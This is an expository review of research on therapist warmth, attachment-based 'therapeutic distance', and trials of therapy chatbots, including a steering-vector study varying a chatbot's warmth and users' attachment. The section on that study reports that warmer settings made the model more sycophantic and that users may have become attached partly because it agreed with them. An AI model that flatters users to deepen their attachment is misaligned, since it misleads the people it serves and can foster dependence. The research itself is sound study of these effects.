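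Patients may improve because they feel understood. The association could also arise because patients in a good mood rate both their therapist and their own symptoms more favorably. But mood can't fully explain the association between the alliance and outcomes, since Flückiger and colleagues found it was similar whether patients, therapists or observers rated the alliance.

Therapists can also misjudge how they come across. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* reports an experiment comparing emotion-focused and solution-focused conversations. Participants playing the therapist rated themselves as more empathic in the emotion-focused conversations, but the clients' ratings of their empathy hardly differed (58.4 against 58.2 on the same scale), and neither did the clients' ratings of the bond. The experiment used role play rather than real treatment, but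 it suggests that a conversation about solutions doesn't have to feel cold to the client.

Experimenters have also varied warmth directly. *Recognition and Resistance* cites an experiment with simulated therapy in which a warm and competent manner raised people's expectations of success and their ratings of the alliance. The experiment didn't test whether anybody recovered.

### Mallinckrodt's "therapeutic distance"

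An average can hide differences between clients. Some may need a closer therapist and others a more reserved one. The psychologist Brent Mallinckrodt developed this idea from attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby had used to explain how children seek safety from their parents. Bowlby thought that people carry the expectations they form as children into adult relationships, including the one with a therapist.

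People high in attachment anxiety fear abandonment. When upset, they make their distress more visible, watch for signs of rejection and try to get very close to anyone who might comfort them. People high in attachment avoidance turn their attention away from distress and keep their distance from others. A common questionnaire scores the two separately, with statements such as "I resent it when my partner spends time away from me" for anxiety and "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down" for avoidance. People who score low on both are considered secure.

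Mallinckrodt and his collaborators define therapeutic distance as how open client and therapist are with each other, along with the intimacy, immediacy and emotional intensity of the session (Egozi, Talia and colleagues, 2023, *The experience of closeness and distance in the therapeutic relationship*). The theory grew out of interviews with 12 experienced therapists, who said they adjusted this distance on purpose. Mallinckrodt (2015) explains in *Attachment Theory and the Psychotherapy Relationship* that the therapists first gave clients roughly the distance they wanted, then moved in the opposite direction as far as each client could tolerate.

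| | Anxious client | Avoidant client |
|---|---|---|
| Likely complaint at the start | The therapist is too distant | The therapist is too close |
| Where the therapist begins | Close, with plenty of reassurance | Further away, without pressing for feelings |
| How the therapist moves | Gradually further away | Gradually closer |
| What the client should gain | Growing autonomy | Growing engagement |

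In the second session with an anxious client, for example, a therapist might talk through a difficult phone call in detail. By the tenth, the therapist might ask the client what they think they should say.

### How well has the theory held up?

To test the theory, Mallinckrodt and his colleagues wrote the Therapeutic Distance Scale, a client questionnaire with four parts: Too Close, Too Distant, Growing Autonomy and Growing Engagement. In the pilot, 47 university clients completed it midway through therapy, and 34 of them completed it again at the end. As the theory predicts, avoidant clients were more likely to find the therapist too close, and anxious clients were more likely to find the therapist too distant. Among clients who had formed a secure attachment to the therapist, the more avoidant ones reported more growth in engagement, but the anxious ones showed no corresponding growth in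 autonomy.

The next test gave the theory less support. For *Client Attachment as a Predictor of Therapy Outcome and Premature Termination*, a dissertation that Mallinckrodt supervised, Choi (2014) followed 65 clients at a university counselling centre. If the theory is right, therapists who seem too close should be especially harmful to avoidant clients, and therapists who seem too distant should be especially harmful to anxious ones. Choi ran 16 tests of such combinations, and none was significant. Clients of every attachment style reported a weaker alliance when the therapist seemed too close or too distant. The study was too small to rule the theory out, because tests of this kind need at least 200 to 300 people, according to advice Choi cites from Aiken and West (1991).

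The largest test, *The relationship between attachment needs, earned secure therapeutic attachment and outcome* (Jacobsen, Falkenström and colleagues, 2024), studied 330 clients of 44 therapists in Denmark. Clients who reported greater growth in engagement had fewer interpersonal problems at the end of treatment. But the full sequence proposed by the theory did not appear, as Simply Psychology's *Therapeutic Attachment and Outcome In Adult Psychotherapy* explains. Avoidant clients who became securely attached to their therapist did not report more engagement than others, and growing autonomy did not predict better results.

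Egozi and colleagues chose three clients who were especially clear examples of secure, avoidant and anxious attachment, and analysed what they and their therapists said about their sessions. All three clients disliked feeling distant from their therapist, but the avoidant client prevented closeness by revealing very little, and the anxious client complained so forcefully that it confused the therapist. A client's behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to the distance they want, even for a trained therapist in the same room.

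Few of these studies observed how therapists adjusted the distance, and none randomly assigned clients to therapists who did or didn't adjust it. The theory remains a plausible account of what skilled therapists do, but there is little evidence that copying them improves results.

### Can a therapist be too close?

The large meta-analyses can't show whether too much warmth is harmful, because an ordinary correlation measures how well the results fit a straight line. Suppose patients do better with warmer therapists up to a point, and worse beyond it. If few therapists in the studies are past that point, the correlation will still be positive.

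Choi's questionnaire almost guarantees results that appear to show such a curve, with harm at both ends. A client who agrees with "My counselor is pushing me way too hard" has already decided the therapist is doing something wrong. The Too Distant part includes the statement "My counselor is not nearly as helpful as she/he could be", which is a complaint about usefulness as much as distance.

Choi also found that clients who described the therapist as too close at the end were more likely to have left early. However, 17 of the 22 people she counted as leaving early had stopped answering surveys, including the final one, so this result seems to be based on the other five.

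The evidence on dependence is thin. Some clients in Choi's study wanted to merge with their therapist, agreeing with statements like "I yearn to be at one with my counselor." They were less likely to drop out, and Choi suggests that dependency may have kept them coming. If so, staying in therapy is a doubtful sign of success. *Pseudosecure vs. individuated-secure client attachment to therapist* (Mallinckrodt, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) uses "pseudosecure" for an attachment that looks healthy but continues the client's old insecure habits. An anxious client who calls the therapist wonderful every week may be an example.

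In the Danish study, one measure of secure attachment to the therapist was associated with less growth in autonomy, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That might be a sign of dependence. Simply Psychology offers a kinder interpretation, that clients who had always insisted on coping alone were learning to accept help. The autonomy measure can't distinguish between these interpretations because it counts all self-reliance as progress.

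There is also some evidence that coldness harms patients. *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach* describes a US study of LGBT patients, most of whom left early when they found their therapist cold, distant and prejudiced. Prejudice alone could explain why they left.

### What to expect from a chatbot

Nearly all of this research is on human therapists, so it can only suggest a hypothesis about chatbots. If the same pattern holds, users should do somewhat better with a chatbot that they feel understands them and that works towards goals they share. An emotionally distant chatbot would then probably help users a little less whenever its distance made them feel misunderstood.

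Adding sympathetic phrases alone will probably achieve little. A chatbot might do better to guess what the user means, ask whether the guess is right, and drop it if the user says no. It could do that in plain language, without claiming feelings of its own.

Mallinckrodt's theory would also predict that no fixed distance suits everybody. An anxious user might prefer the most affectionate chatbot and keep returning to it, yet benefit more from one that gradually handed decisions back to them. An avoidant user might close the app if it asked about feelings too soon. Satisfaction and frequent use would then be misleading measures of success, particularly for anxious users. But the evidence for matching distance to attachment style is too weak to justify a chatbot guessing a user's style from a few messages and adjusting its manner to fit.

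The effect of empathic phrases is easier to test with chatbots than with therapists. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same exercises and advice, add frequent empathic phrases for only one group, and compare symptoms some weeks later. Judging by research on human therapists, there would probably be little or no difference.

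## Do therapy chatbots work better when they are warmer?

Therapy chatbots have relieved depression and anxiety in several recent trials. Most of these trials compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, so they can't show whether the chatbot's warmth contributed. A few researchers have compared more and less sympathetic versions of the same program. In the largest such trial of a mental health program, people used the more sympathetic version for longer, but at the end they were no less depressed than people who used the other version.

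### Trials that compare a chatbot with no chatbot

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that uses generative AI to compose each reply instead of choosing it from a script. They tested it with 210 adults, some of whom used it while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than waiting did. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, symptoms fell by 51% in users with depression, 31% in those with generalised anxiety and 19% in those with eating disorders.

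Those percentages are changes from each user's own starting point. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some of them would have improved anyway. Therabot's effect is how much more its users improved than people on the waiting list, not the whole 51%.

Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot, the equivalent of roughly eight therapy sessions, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). They rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with an in-person therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, likened the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial had no group that saw a human therapist, so these comparisons rely on other studies with different patients. Clinicians also monitored Therabot's replies, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. Therabot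 had the same manner with everyone who used it, so the trial can't show whether its warmth affected the results.

The Israeli trial mentioned earlier did include human treatment. Its 995 students used a chatbot called Kai, attended group therapy or were put on a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026) that Kai users' anxiety improved by 2.17 points more on the GAD-7 than in the therapy group (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than in the waiting group. Their depression improved by 1.99 points more on the PHQ-9 than in the waiting group. Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

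The two anxiety figures are almost identical, so group therapy did no better than waiting. In July the team published a second paper, on 977 students, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). Its design is so similar that it may cover many of the same people. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, describes two experiments. In the second paper, average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 points with Kai and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in each of the other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage over group therapy came from anxiety rising in the therapy groups.

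The trial in Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel. Students could open Kai in a messaging app during a sleepless night, while the groups met once a week. This easier access could explain the difference in anxiety even if Kai's tone had been quite cool.

Kai also had licensed clinicians who reviewed messages that software had flagged because they suggested acute distress, and who could step in. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* points out that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up. According to HCPLive, Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot.

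A friendly chatbot doesn't always reduce symptoms. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 US students to a waiting list or to Flourish, an app with a chatbot that adjusts its tone to the user's mood. Over six weeks, app users came to report more positive feelings than the waiting group, and their loneliness fell faster, but their depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The researchers had not recruited students with clinical problems, so they had fewer symptoms to reduce. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker, and a third advises it and owns shares.

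In a pilot trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026), 44 adults used an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, in which people look for small steps that would improve their situation. Another 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about their problems, and 43 did neither. After three weeks, both chatbot groups were less depressed on the PHQ-9 than the third group, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations, and hardly differed from each other. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the chatbots. Still, much of the benefit may come from things they had in common, such as the chance to describe a problem and get an attentive reply. Part of it may also come from participants knowing that they had been given a chatbot while others got nothing.

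### What does an alliance with a chatbot measure?

Trials of chatbots often report alliance scores, and most don't measure warmth any more directly than that. The scores usually come from a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of its questions are about the user's bond with the chatbot, such as whether the user feels appreciated.

Users have given high scores even to older, less fluent chatbots. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) judged Woebot users' ratings comparable to published ratings for other kinds of cognitive behavioural therapy, including face-to-face treatment. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people with signs of anxiety or depression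 who had installed Wysa within the previous five days. Their average rating was 3.64 for the whole alliance and 3.98 for the bond. Employees of the apps' makers worked on both studies.

People who dislike an app usually delete it and are then unlikely to answer questions about their bond with it. Only 226 of the Wysa users completed the questionnaire again three days later. Their average alliance score was higher than the first average, but this may be partly because users with weaker bonds had dropped out. A similar problem affects a University of Sussex analysis of feedback from 4,000 Wysa users, which linked emotional intimacy with the app to more successful therapy. Users who felt close to Wysa or thought it had helped had more reason to write feedback than those who found it useless and left in the first week.

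In the trial of Kai, students who reported a stronger alliance saw their symptoms improve more. The standardised coefficient was −0.58, meaning that a student whose alliance was one standard deviation above average would be expected to do better on symptoms by 0.58 standard deviations. This isn't directly comparable to the correlation of about 0.28 in human therapy, because it comes from a statistical model with several linked variables.

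Participants were randomly assigned to use Kai, but the strength of their alliance with it was not randomized. As with human therapists, recovery or a good mood may have raised their alliance ratings, so the coefficient shows only a correlation, not that making Kai warmer would have helped anyone.

The July paper also bears on Mallinckrodt's idea that anxious and avoidant clients need different distances. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.6 points among students high in attachment anxiety and by 1.6 points among those low in it. Students high in avoidance also benefited slightly more than those low in it (2.4 points compared with 2.0), although the theory implies that a supportive, always-present helper would put them off. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot suits avoidant people because they keep control of the conversation. Users can set their own distance by ignoring a question about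 feelings or closing the app, without offending anybody.

### One online course with two kinds of reply

The closest test of warmth is *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, a trial in Japan by So, Sekizawa and colleagues. They recruited 1,187 adults online and randomly assigned two thirds to a six-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy without a therapist, and the rest to a waiting list. Each week, people on the course watched a 15-minute video and filled in a "thought record", writing down an upsetting situation, what they thought and felt, and other ways of seeing it.

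The two course groups got different replies to what they wrote. Suppose a woman wrote that her manager had ignored her in a meeting and she was probably about to lose her job. In the sympathetic version, software analysed her text, and an animated character with a matching expression, such as a sad face, offered an empathic message. The software could also give advice, for instance if she had entered a thought where a feeling belonged. In the neutral version, the character kept a blank face and said something like "Uh-huh", whatever she had written. The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so people with the neutral version did not know about the sympathetic one.

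| | Sympathetic version | Neutral version | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 at the start | 8.79 | 8.73 | 8.81 |
| After 7 weeks | 7.90 | 7.75 | 8.28 |
| Three months later | 7.37 | 7.17 | 7.86 |
| Attended at least three of six sessions | 47.5% | 39.8% | – |

Sympathy made no detectable difference to depression. The neutral group scored slightly lower at both later measurements, but chance could easily explain that. Given the margins of error, the sympathetic version is unlikely to have been better by more than about half a point. The smallest change that matters to patients is about three points, according to So and colleagues.

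This is weaker evidence against warmth than it might seem, because neither version did significantly better than the waiting list. If a course barely helps, there is little benefit for sympathy to increase. Most participants also had only mild symptoms or none; 36% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for probable depression. About half of those on the course skipped the first week's exercise, so many hardly saw either kind of reply.

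Fewer people in both groups did the exercise as the weeks went by, but participation fell more slowly with the sympathetic version. By week six, a little over 40% of that group were still doing it, compared with around 30% of the neutral group.

The researchers express this as an odds ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.39), which describes how quickly the two groups diverged, not how much higher the odds of participating were in any given week. In the neutral group, the odds that a person would do that week's exercise fell by about 25% each week (a multiplier of 0.751). In the sympathetic group, they fell by only about 8% (0.751 × 1.229 = 0.923). The researchers found no other significant difference between the groups in their model.

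People who kept coming were not necessarily happier with the course. Average satisfaction was about 21 out of 32 in both groups.

The trial seems to be much older than the paper, which appeared in 2026. Its ethics approval number is 20150807, which suggests August 2015, years before chatbots were built on large language models. The software was trained on 28,718 earlier thought records and did not converse. A modern model could give a far more relevant reply to the woman's worry about her manager, so it might keep more people involved. It might also help them more, but a trial of the older software can't show whether it would.

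The comparison also combined several design choices, since the sympathetic version differed from the neutral one in its empathic messages, advice, facial expressions and attention to what the user had written. A neutral character that replied, "You have written a feeling in the column for thoughts," would have been responsive without being warm, and it might also have kept people going.

### Why an odds ratio of 10 is weak evidence for empathy

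So and colleagues tried to separate the effects of empathy and advice in an exploratory analysis. People who received an empathic message in week 1 had 9.99 times the odds of taking part in later weeks (95% confidence interval 5.80 to 17.21). For advice, the odds ratio was 2.37 and not statistically significant (0.96 to 5.83). The researchers concluded that empathic feedback was a key reason people stayed.

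But people received feedback only if they did the week 1 exercise. Those who skipped it got no empathic message, and people who skip the first week of a course are much more likely to skip the second.

In a hypothetical group of 200 people using the sympathetic version, 100 do the first exercise and receive an empathic message, and 100 skip it. The following week, 70 of those who did the exercise return, compared with 19 of those who skipped it. The odds of taking part are 70 to 30 in the first group and 19 to 81 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 10. The ratio would be just as large if the messages had no effect and the first group were simply more motivated from the start. The researchers adjusted for age, depression and several other characteristics, but not for this initial motivation.

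The figure for advice may be lower because of who received it. The software gave advice partly when an entry was unclear or in the wrong place, so those people may have been struggling with the exercise and given up for that reason, however useful the advice was. To compare empathy with advice fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign people who had done the first exercise to receive one or the other.

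Another exploratory analysis looked only at people who started with at least mild symptoms and attended three or more sessions. After seven weeks, the neutral group was less depressed than the waiting list by 1.08 points, while the sympathetic group showed no significant benefit. Three months later, the sympathetic group had the advantage on a different measure. Its share of people scoring 10 or more was 15 percentage points lower than the waiting list's, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). So and colleagues suggest that the benefits of empathy may come slowly but last. That is possible, but these groups were no longer random, since the kind of reply had affected who attended three sessions. The researchers also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so an isolated result like this one is more likely to be due to chance.

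### Does a more perceptive chatbot create a stronger bond?

For *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues recruited 160 American adults in October 2023 to use one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks. One version followed scripts and rules. The other had the same exercises but used a language model to respond to what people typed.

Both versions tried to summarize the user's problem and asked whether the summary was right. If someone called the day stressful and then mentioned feeling depressed, the generative version might reply that the stress seemed to have left them feeling low. Users agreed with 98% of the generative version's summaries (286 of 292) and 69% of the scripted version's (178 of 258). This measures accurate understanding, which research on human therapists found mattered more than the number of empathic remarks.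 But a language model can easily pass this test by slightly reordering the user's own words.

The improvement did not lead to a stronger bond. Users of both versions rated the bond an average of 3.9 out of 5 after two weeks, and their satisfaction was nearly the same. Users of the generative version used it on slightly more days (10 compared with 9) but had fewer sessions (10.7 compared with 12.7). They may have been less interested, or they may have reached the point sooner because they didn't have to correct the chatbot.

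Participants may not have known which version they had. At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the scripted group guessed correctly. If they could choose only between the two versions, about two thirds of each group guessed that they had the generative one.

Campellone and colleagues designed the trial to check safety and did not recruit enough people to detect modest differences between the versions. The trial lasted only two weeks and had no symptom results to compare. Woebot Health paid for it and employed all 15 authors. Still, users bonded with the scripted program (bond score 3.9) even though Woebot's makers present it as a friendly helper that is explicitly neither a human nor a therapist. A chatbot doesn't seem to need to pose as a person for users to feel supported.

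More fluent empathy can also go wrong in new ways. When one user said only that they were "hungover", the generative version replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply was warm, but it was a guess, and the user might have been worried about their drinking.

Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard had tested a program's social manner separately from its content before either trial, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005). They asked 101 people to talk every day for a month to an animated exercise adviser. Some people had an adviser with social skills meant to build a relationship, and others had one that kept to the task. People liked and trusted the sociable adviser more, and wanted more strongly to keep working with it.

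### Comparing trials with one another

Another way to study warmth is to ask whether trials of warmer chatbots had better results. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 review, pooled 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants. On average, people with a chatbot ended up less depressed than the comparison groups by 0.46 standard deviations. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 1.02 to a harm of 0.10, so the effect is not statistically significant. (The abstract also prints a p-value of .01, which is inconsistent with that interval.)

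The trials' results also varied widely. One small trial of Woebot from 2017 found a very large benefit of 3.30 standard deviations, and leaving it out removed much of the variation. When Huang and colleagues corrected for small trials with disappointing results that may never have been published, the average benefit fell to 0.13 standard deviations. They rated the certainty of the evidence on symptoms as very low.

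Reviewers read the published descriptions of the chatbots and scored each one from 1 to 5 on six features. One was emotional responsiveness, the ability to adapt empathic replies to the user. The review then compared trials of high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots.

| Emotional responsiveness | Odds of completing the programme, compared with control group | Reduction in depression, in standard deviations |
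|---|---|---|
| High | 3.03 times (1.45 to 6.36) | 0.63 (0.19 to 1.07) |
| Low | 0.87 times (0.53 to 1.44) | 0.42 (0.09 to 0.76) |

The difference in completion is clear, but the ranges for depression overlap so much that responsiveness may not have affected depression. This resembles the Japanese result. But people were not randomly assigned to trials with responsive or unresponsive chatbots, and the trials differed in many other ways. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review limited to university students, covers 23 sets of studies that lasted from one to 16 weeks, with comparison groups ranging from waiting lists to other chatbots.

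The scores are also weak because reviewers judged the chatbots by what their developers had written about them, so a team that described its chatbot's empathy at length could earn a high score for ordinary replies. Good features also tended to occur together. The Chinese chatbot XiaoE was rated high on all six, so we can't tell from its results which of them mattered. Structured, personal feedback was more strongly associated with completion (4.62 times the odds) than emotional responsiveness was. People may stay with a program because it responds to what they do, and sympathy may be only one sign that it does.

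### Staying longer and getting better

The evidence modestly favours chatbots that respond with some sympathy, at least for engagement. The Japanese trial is the best support because it randomly assigned participants to different kinds of reply, and the comparison between trials also supports this conclusion. Neither result establishes that the sympathy itself kept people involved. The feature worth copying is a reply that fits what the user wrote, and these trials provide no evidence that expressing affection or claiming to have feelings would add to its effect.

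No trial so far has shown that a warmer chatbot reduces symptoms more. Even if sympathy keeps more people on a course, the added benefit could be very small. In the Japanese trial, about 8 more people in every 100 attended at least three sessions with the sympathetic version. If each of them improved by one point on the PHQ-9, roughly the benefit the neutral version showed among people who attended that often, the average for the whole group would improve by 0.08 points, far too little for even a large trial to detect. A more effective course would produce a larger benefit from the same increase in attendance.

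The link seems stronger in Kai's data, since students who sent more messages had less anxiety at the end, even after Shoshani and colleagues adjusted for their starting level. But again, students chose how much to write, and those who found Kai helpful had more reason to keep writing.

The loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, twice as long as the least lonely. Their anxiety also improved more, so the extra time may have helped, but a chatbot that made students dependent could produce the same usage figures.

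Using a chatbot may also change what people want from human therapists. *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments with 1,175 people. Some discussed a personal problem with a language model playing a psychotherapist and practical problem-solver, and others with one playing a neutral interviewer. Those who talked to the therapist version became less inclined to seek help only from a human therapist, though they could still plan to use both. The therapist version differed in the practical help it offered as well as in its manner, so warmth may not have been the cause.

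A designer therefore can't justify a very affectionate chatbot by pointing to better recovery. The "uh-huh" version in Japan left people no more depressed than the sympathetic one, so there is no sign yet that moderate restraint leaves users with much worse symptoms, at least when those symptoms are mild. No trial has yet given people with more serious depression an effective treatment from a modern language model and compared warm and cool versions with the same advice. Kirk and colleagues have varied a language model's warmth directly, but their experiment mainly provides evidence about attachment and dependence.

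## Does a cooler chatbot create less dependence?

A cooler chatbot probably creates slightly less dependence, but researchers have not shown this in patients. The evidence also doesn't support making a chatbot as cold as possible. In a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults, people grew more attached to warm versions of a chatbot than to cold ones. In another large trial, an engaging voice and a neutral voice had similar effects, while the people who chose to use the chatbot most ended up worse off.

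### Adjusting warmth inside the model

Developers usually set a chatbot's manner with written instructions such as "be friendly and informal". Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal workings instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers (activations), which later layers use to choose the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and researchers add it to the activations at one layer:

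new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector is added. At λ = +1, the most relationship-seeking setting in the trial, the researchers added one copy of the vector, which made the model warm, sociable and personal. At λ = −1, they subtracted one copy, which made it cold and formal. At λ = 0, the model behaved as usual.

To find the vector, the team assembled about 16,000 examples, each with two replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They trained the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. This requires access to a model's internals, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model much smaller than the leading ones.

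Steering gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily talk the model out of it. In tests, simulated users said things like "talk to me like we're close friends" halfway through a conversation. Models with only written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28, which is somewhat warmer than that model's default setting. Scores had been rising by nearly one point a year on the ten-point scale.

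### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the 2,028 UK adults from their survey to one of five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people in each. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

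A further 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. They came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within each.

The main measure of attachment was separation distress. Every week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People who used the two warm settings scored 6.04 points higher than people who used the two cold ones. Average scores on most of the attachment measures were in the forties, so warmth made a noticeable difference but did not move people from indifference to strong attachment.

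The table gives other differences on the same 0 to 100 scale, for the chatbot's manner and for the topic.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
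| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

Warmth had its largest effects on how the relationship felt, but the topic affected reliance more than warmth did. The reliance score combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice that week. Part of the topic's effect may reflect what people could act on, since someone who has talked about sleeping badly can try the advice the same night, which is harder after a debate about government policy.

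A mental health chatbot can't avoid emotional topics, so its designers can only change how it handles them. In this trial, a colder manner reduced reliance by less than three points. That benefit is small, but participants did not find the colder chatbot less helpful.

Memory had little effect on attachment. People could tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory mostly made no difference to how they rated it. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher on how much it had adapted to them. Removing memory may therefore do little to prevent attachment if the chatbot still sounds warm and familiar.

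### Wanting it more, liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after the game has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this wanting without liking among chatbot users.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People found the warm chatbots slightly less engaging than they had at first, and the cold ones more engaging than before. A company that tests two versions in a single session would overestimate how much its customers will enjoy the warmer one after a month.

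Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer settings. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same period, they felt less understood by the chatbot, especially a warm one. Excitement fades in human friendships too, but Kirk and colleagues argue that healthy friendships deepen in return. The relationships with the chatbot showed no sign of deepening.

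Attachment, engagement and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the chatbot less at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a difficult childhood may cause similar discomfort.

This complicates the case for distance. If a company cools an effusive chatbot from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5, its users may become more attached to it, because it has lost the features that put them off. The typical 2025 model, at λ = 0.28, was already fairly close to the peak. To reduce attachment reliably, a designer might have to make an assistant noticeably plainer than most people are used to. The warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, so people may have become attached partly because it agreed with them.

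### How many more people showed the pattern?

The researchers also estimated how each participant's liking for the chatbot and separation distress changed over time. Liking was based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and distress was measured weekly. They treated falling liking combined with rising distress as a sign of dependence, and 23.0% of participants showed this pattern. Another 45.2% grew to like the chatbot more and became sadder about stopping, 18.1% declined on both measures, and 13.8% liked it more without becoming sadder.

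To compare the settings, the researchers used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people, about one more showed the pattern with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, or about 4.3 more in every 100. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the pattern occurred in roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot and 21% of those with a cold one.

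Among people who discussed emotional topics, one more person was also affected for every 23 than among those who discussed political ones. The difference was one more for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, or roughly 27% compared with 18%. Discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot is the closest of these combinations to confiding in a friendly assistant.

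However, the pattern is a weak sign of dependence. The main classification considered only whether each trend rose or fell, so it could include a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness grew slightly. Warm chatbots also began with an 11-point lead in engagement, which left more room for disappointment. Someone who tired of the novelty but was sorry when a pleasant, paid study ended would fit the definition even if they didn't need the chatbot.

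### Saying goodbye

Questionnaires depend on people's honesty and self-knowledge, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Participants received the same pay either way, so those who said goodbye gave up some of their own time.

Even so, 44% said goodbye. They reported much more separation distress than those who left without doing so (65.6 compared with 35.9), which suggests that they weren't just being polite. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

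Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm chatbot, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one (λ = −1), so the warm settings together did not differ significantly from the cold settings. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. The difference is large, although 15.8% is only about 25 people if about 44% of those at the coldest setting said goodbye. The chatbot at λ = −0.5 was also cooler than normal but didn't provoke this reaction.

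### Did the attachment do any harm?

After four weeks, people with warm and cold chatbots had similar emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Warm chatbots left people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month.

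People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off and those who debated politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time that could have been better spent, rather than causing direct harm.

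These results also cast some doubt on the idea that emotional distance keeps people safe. The cold versions reduced attachment, but they didn't make people measurably healthier or less lonely. But the trial held use to about ten minutes a day, so it can't show what happens to someone who talks to an affectionate chatbot for three hours every night, which is the kind of use that most worries advocates of distance.

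### A trial in which voice made no difference

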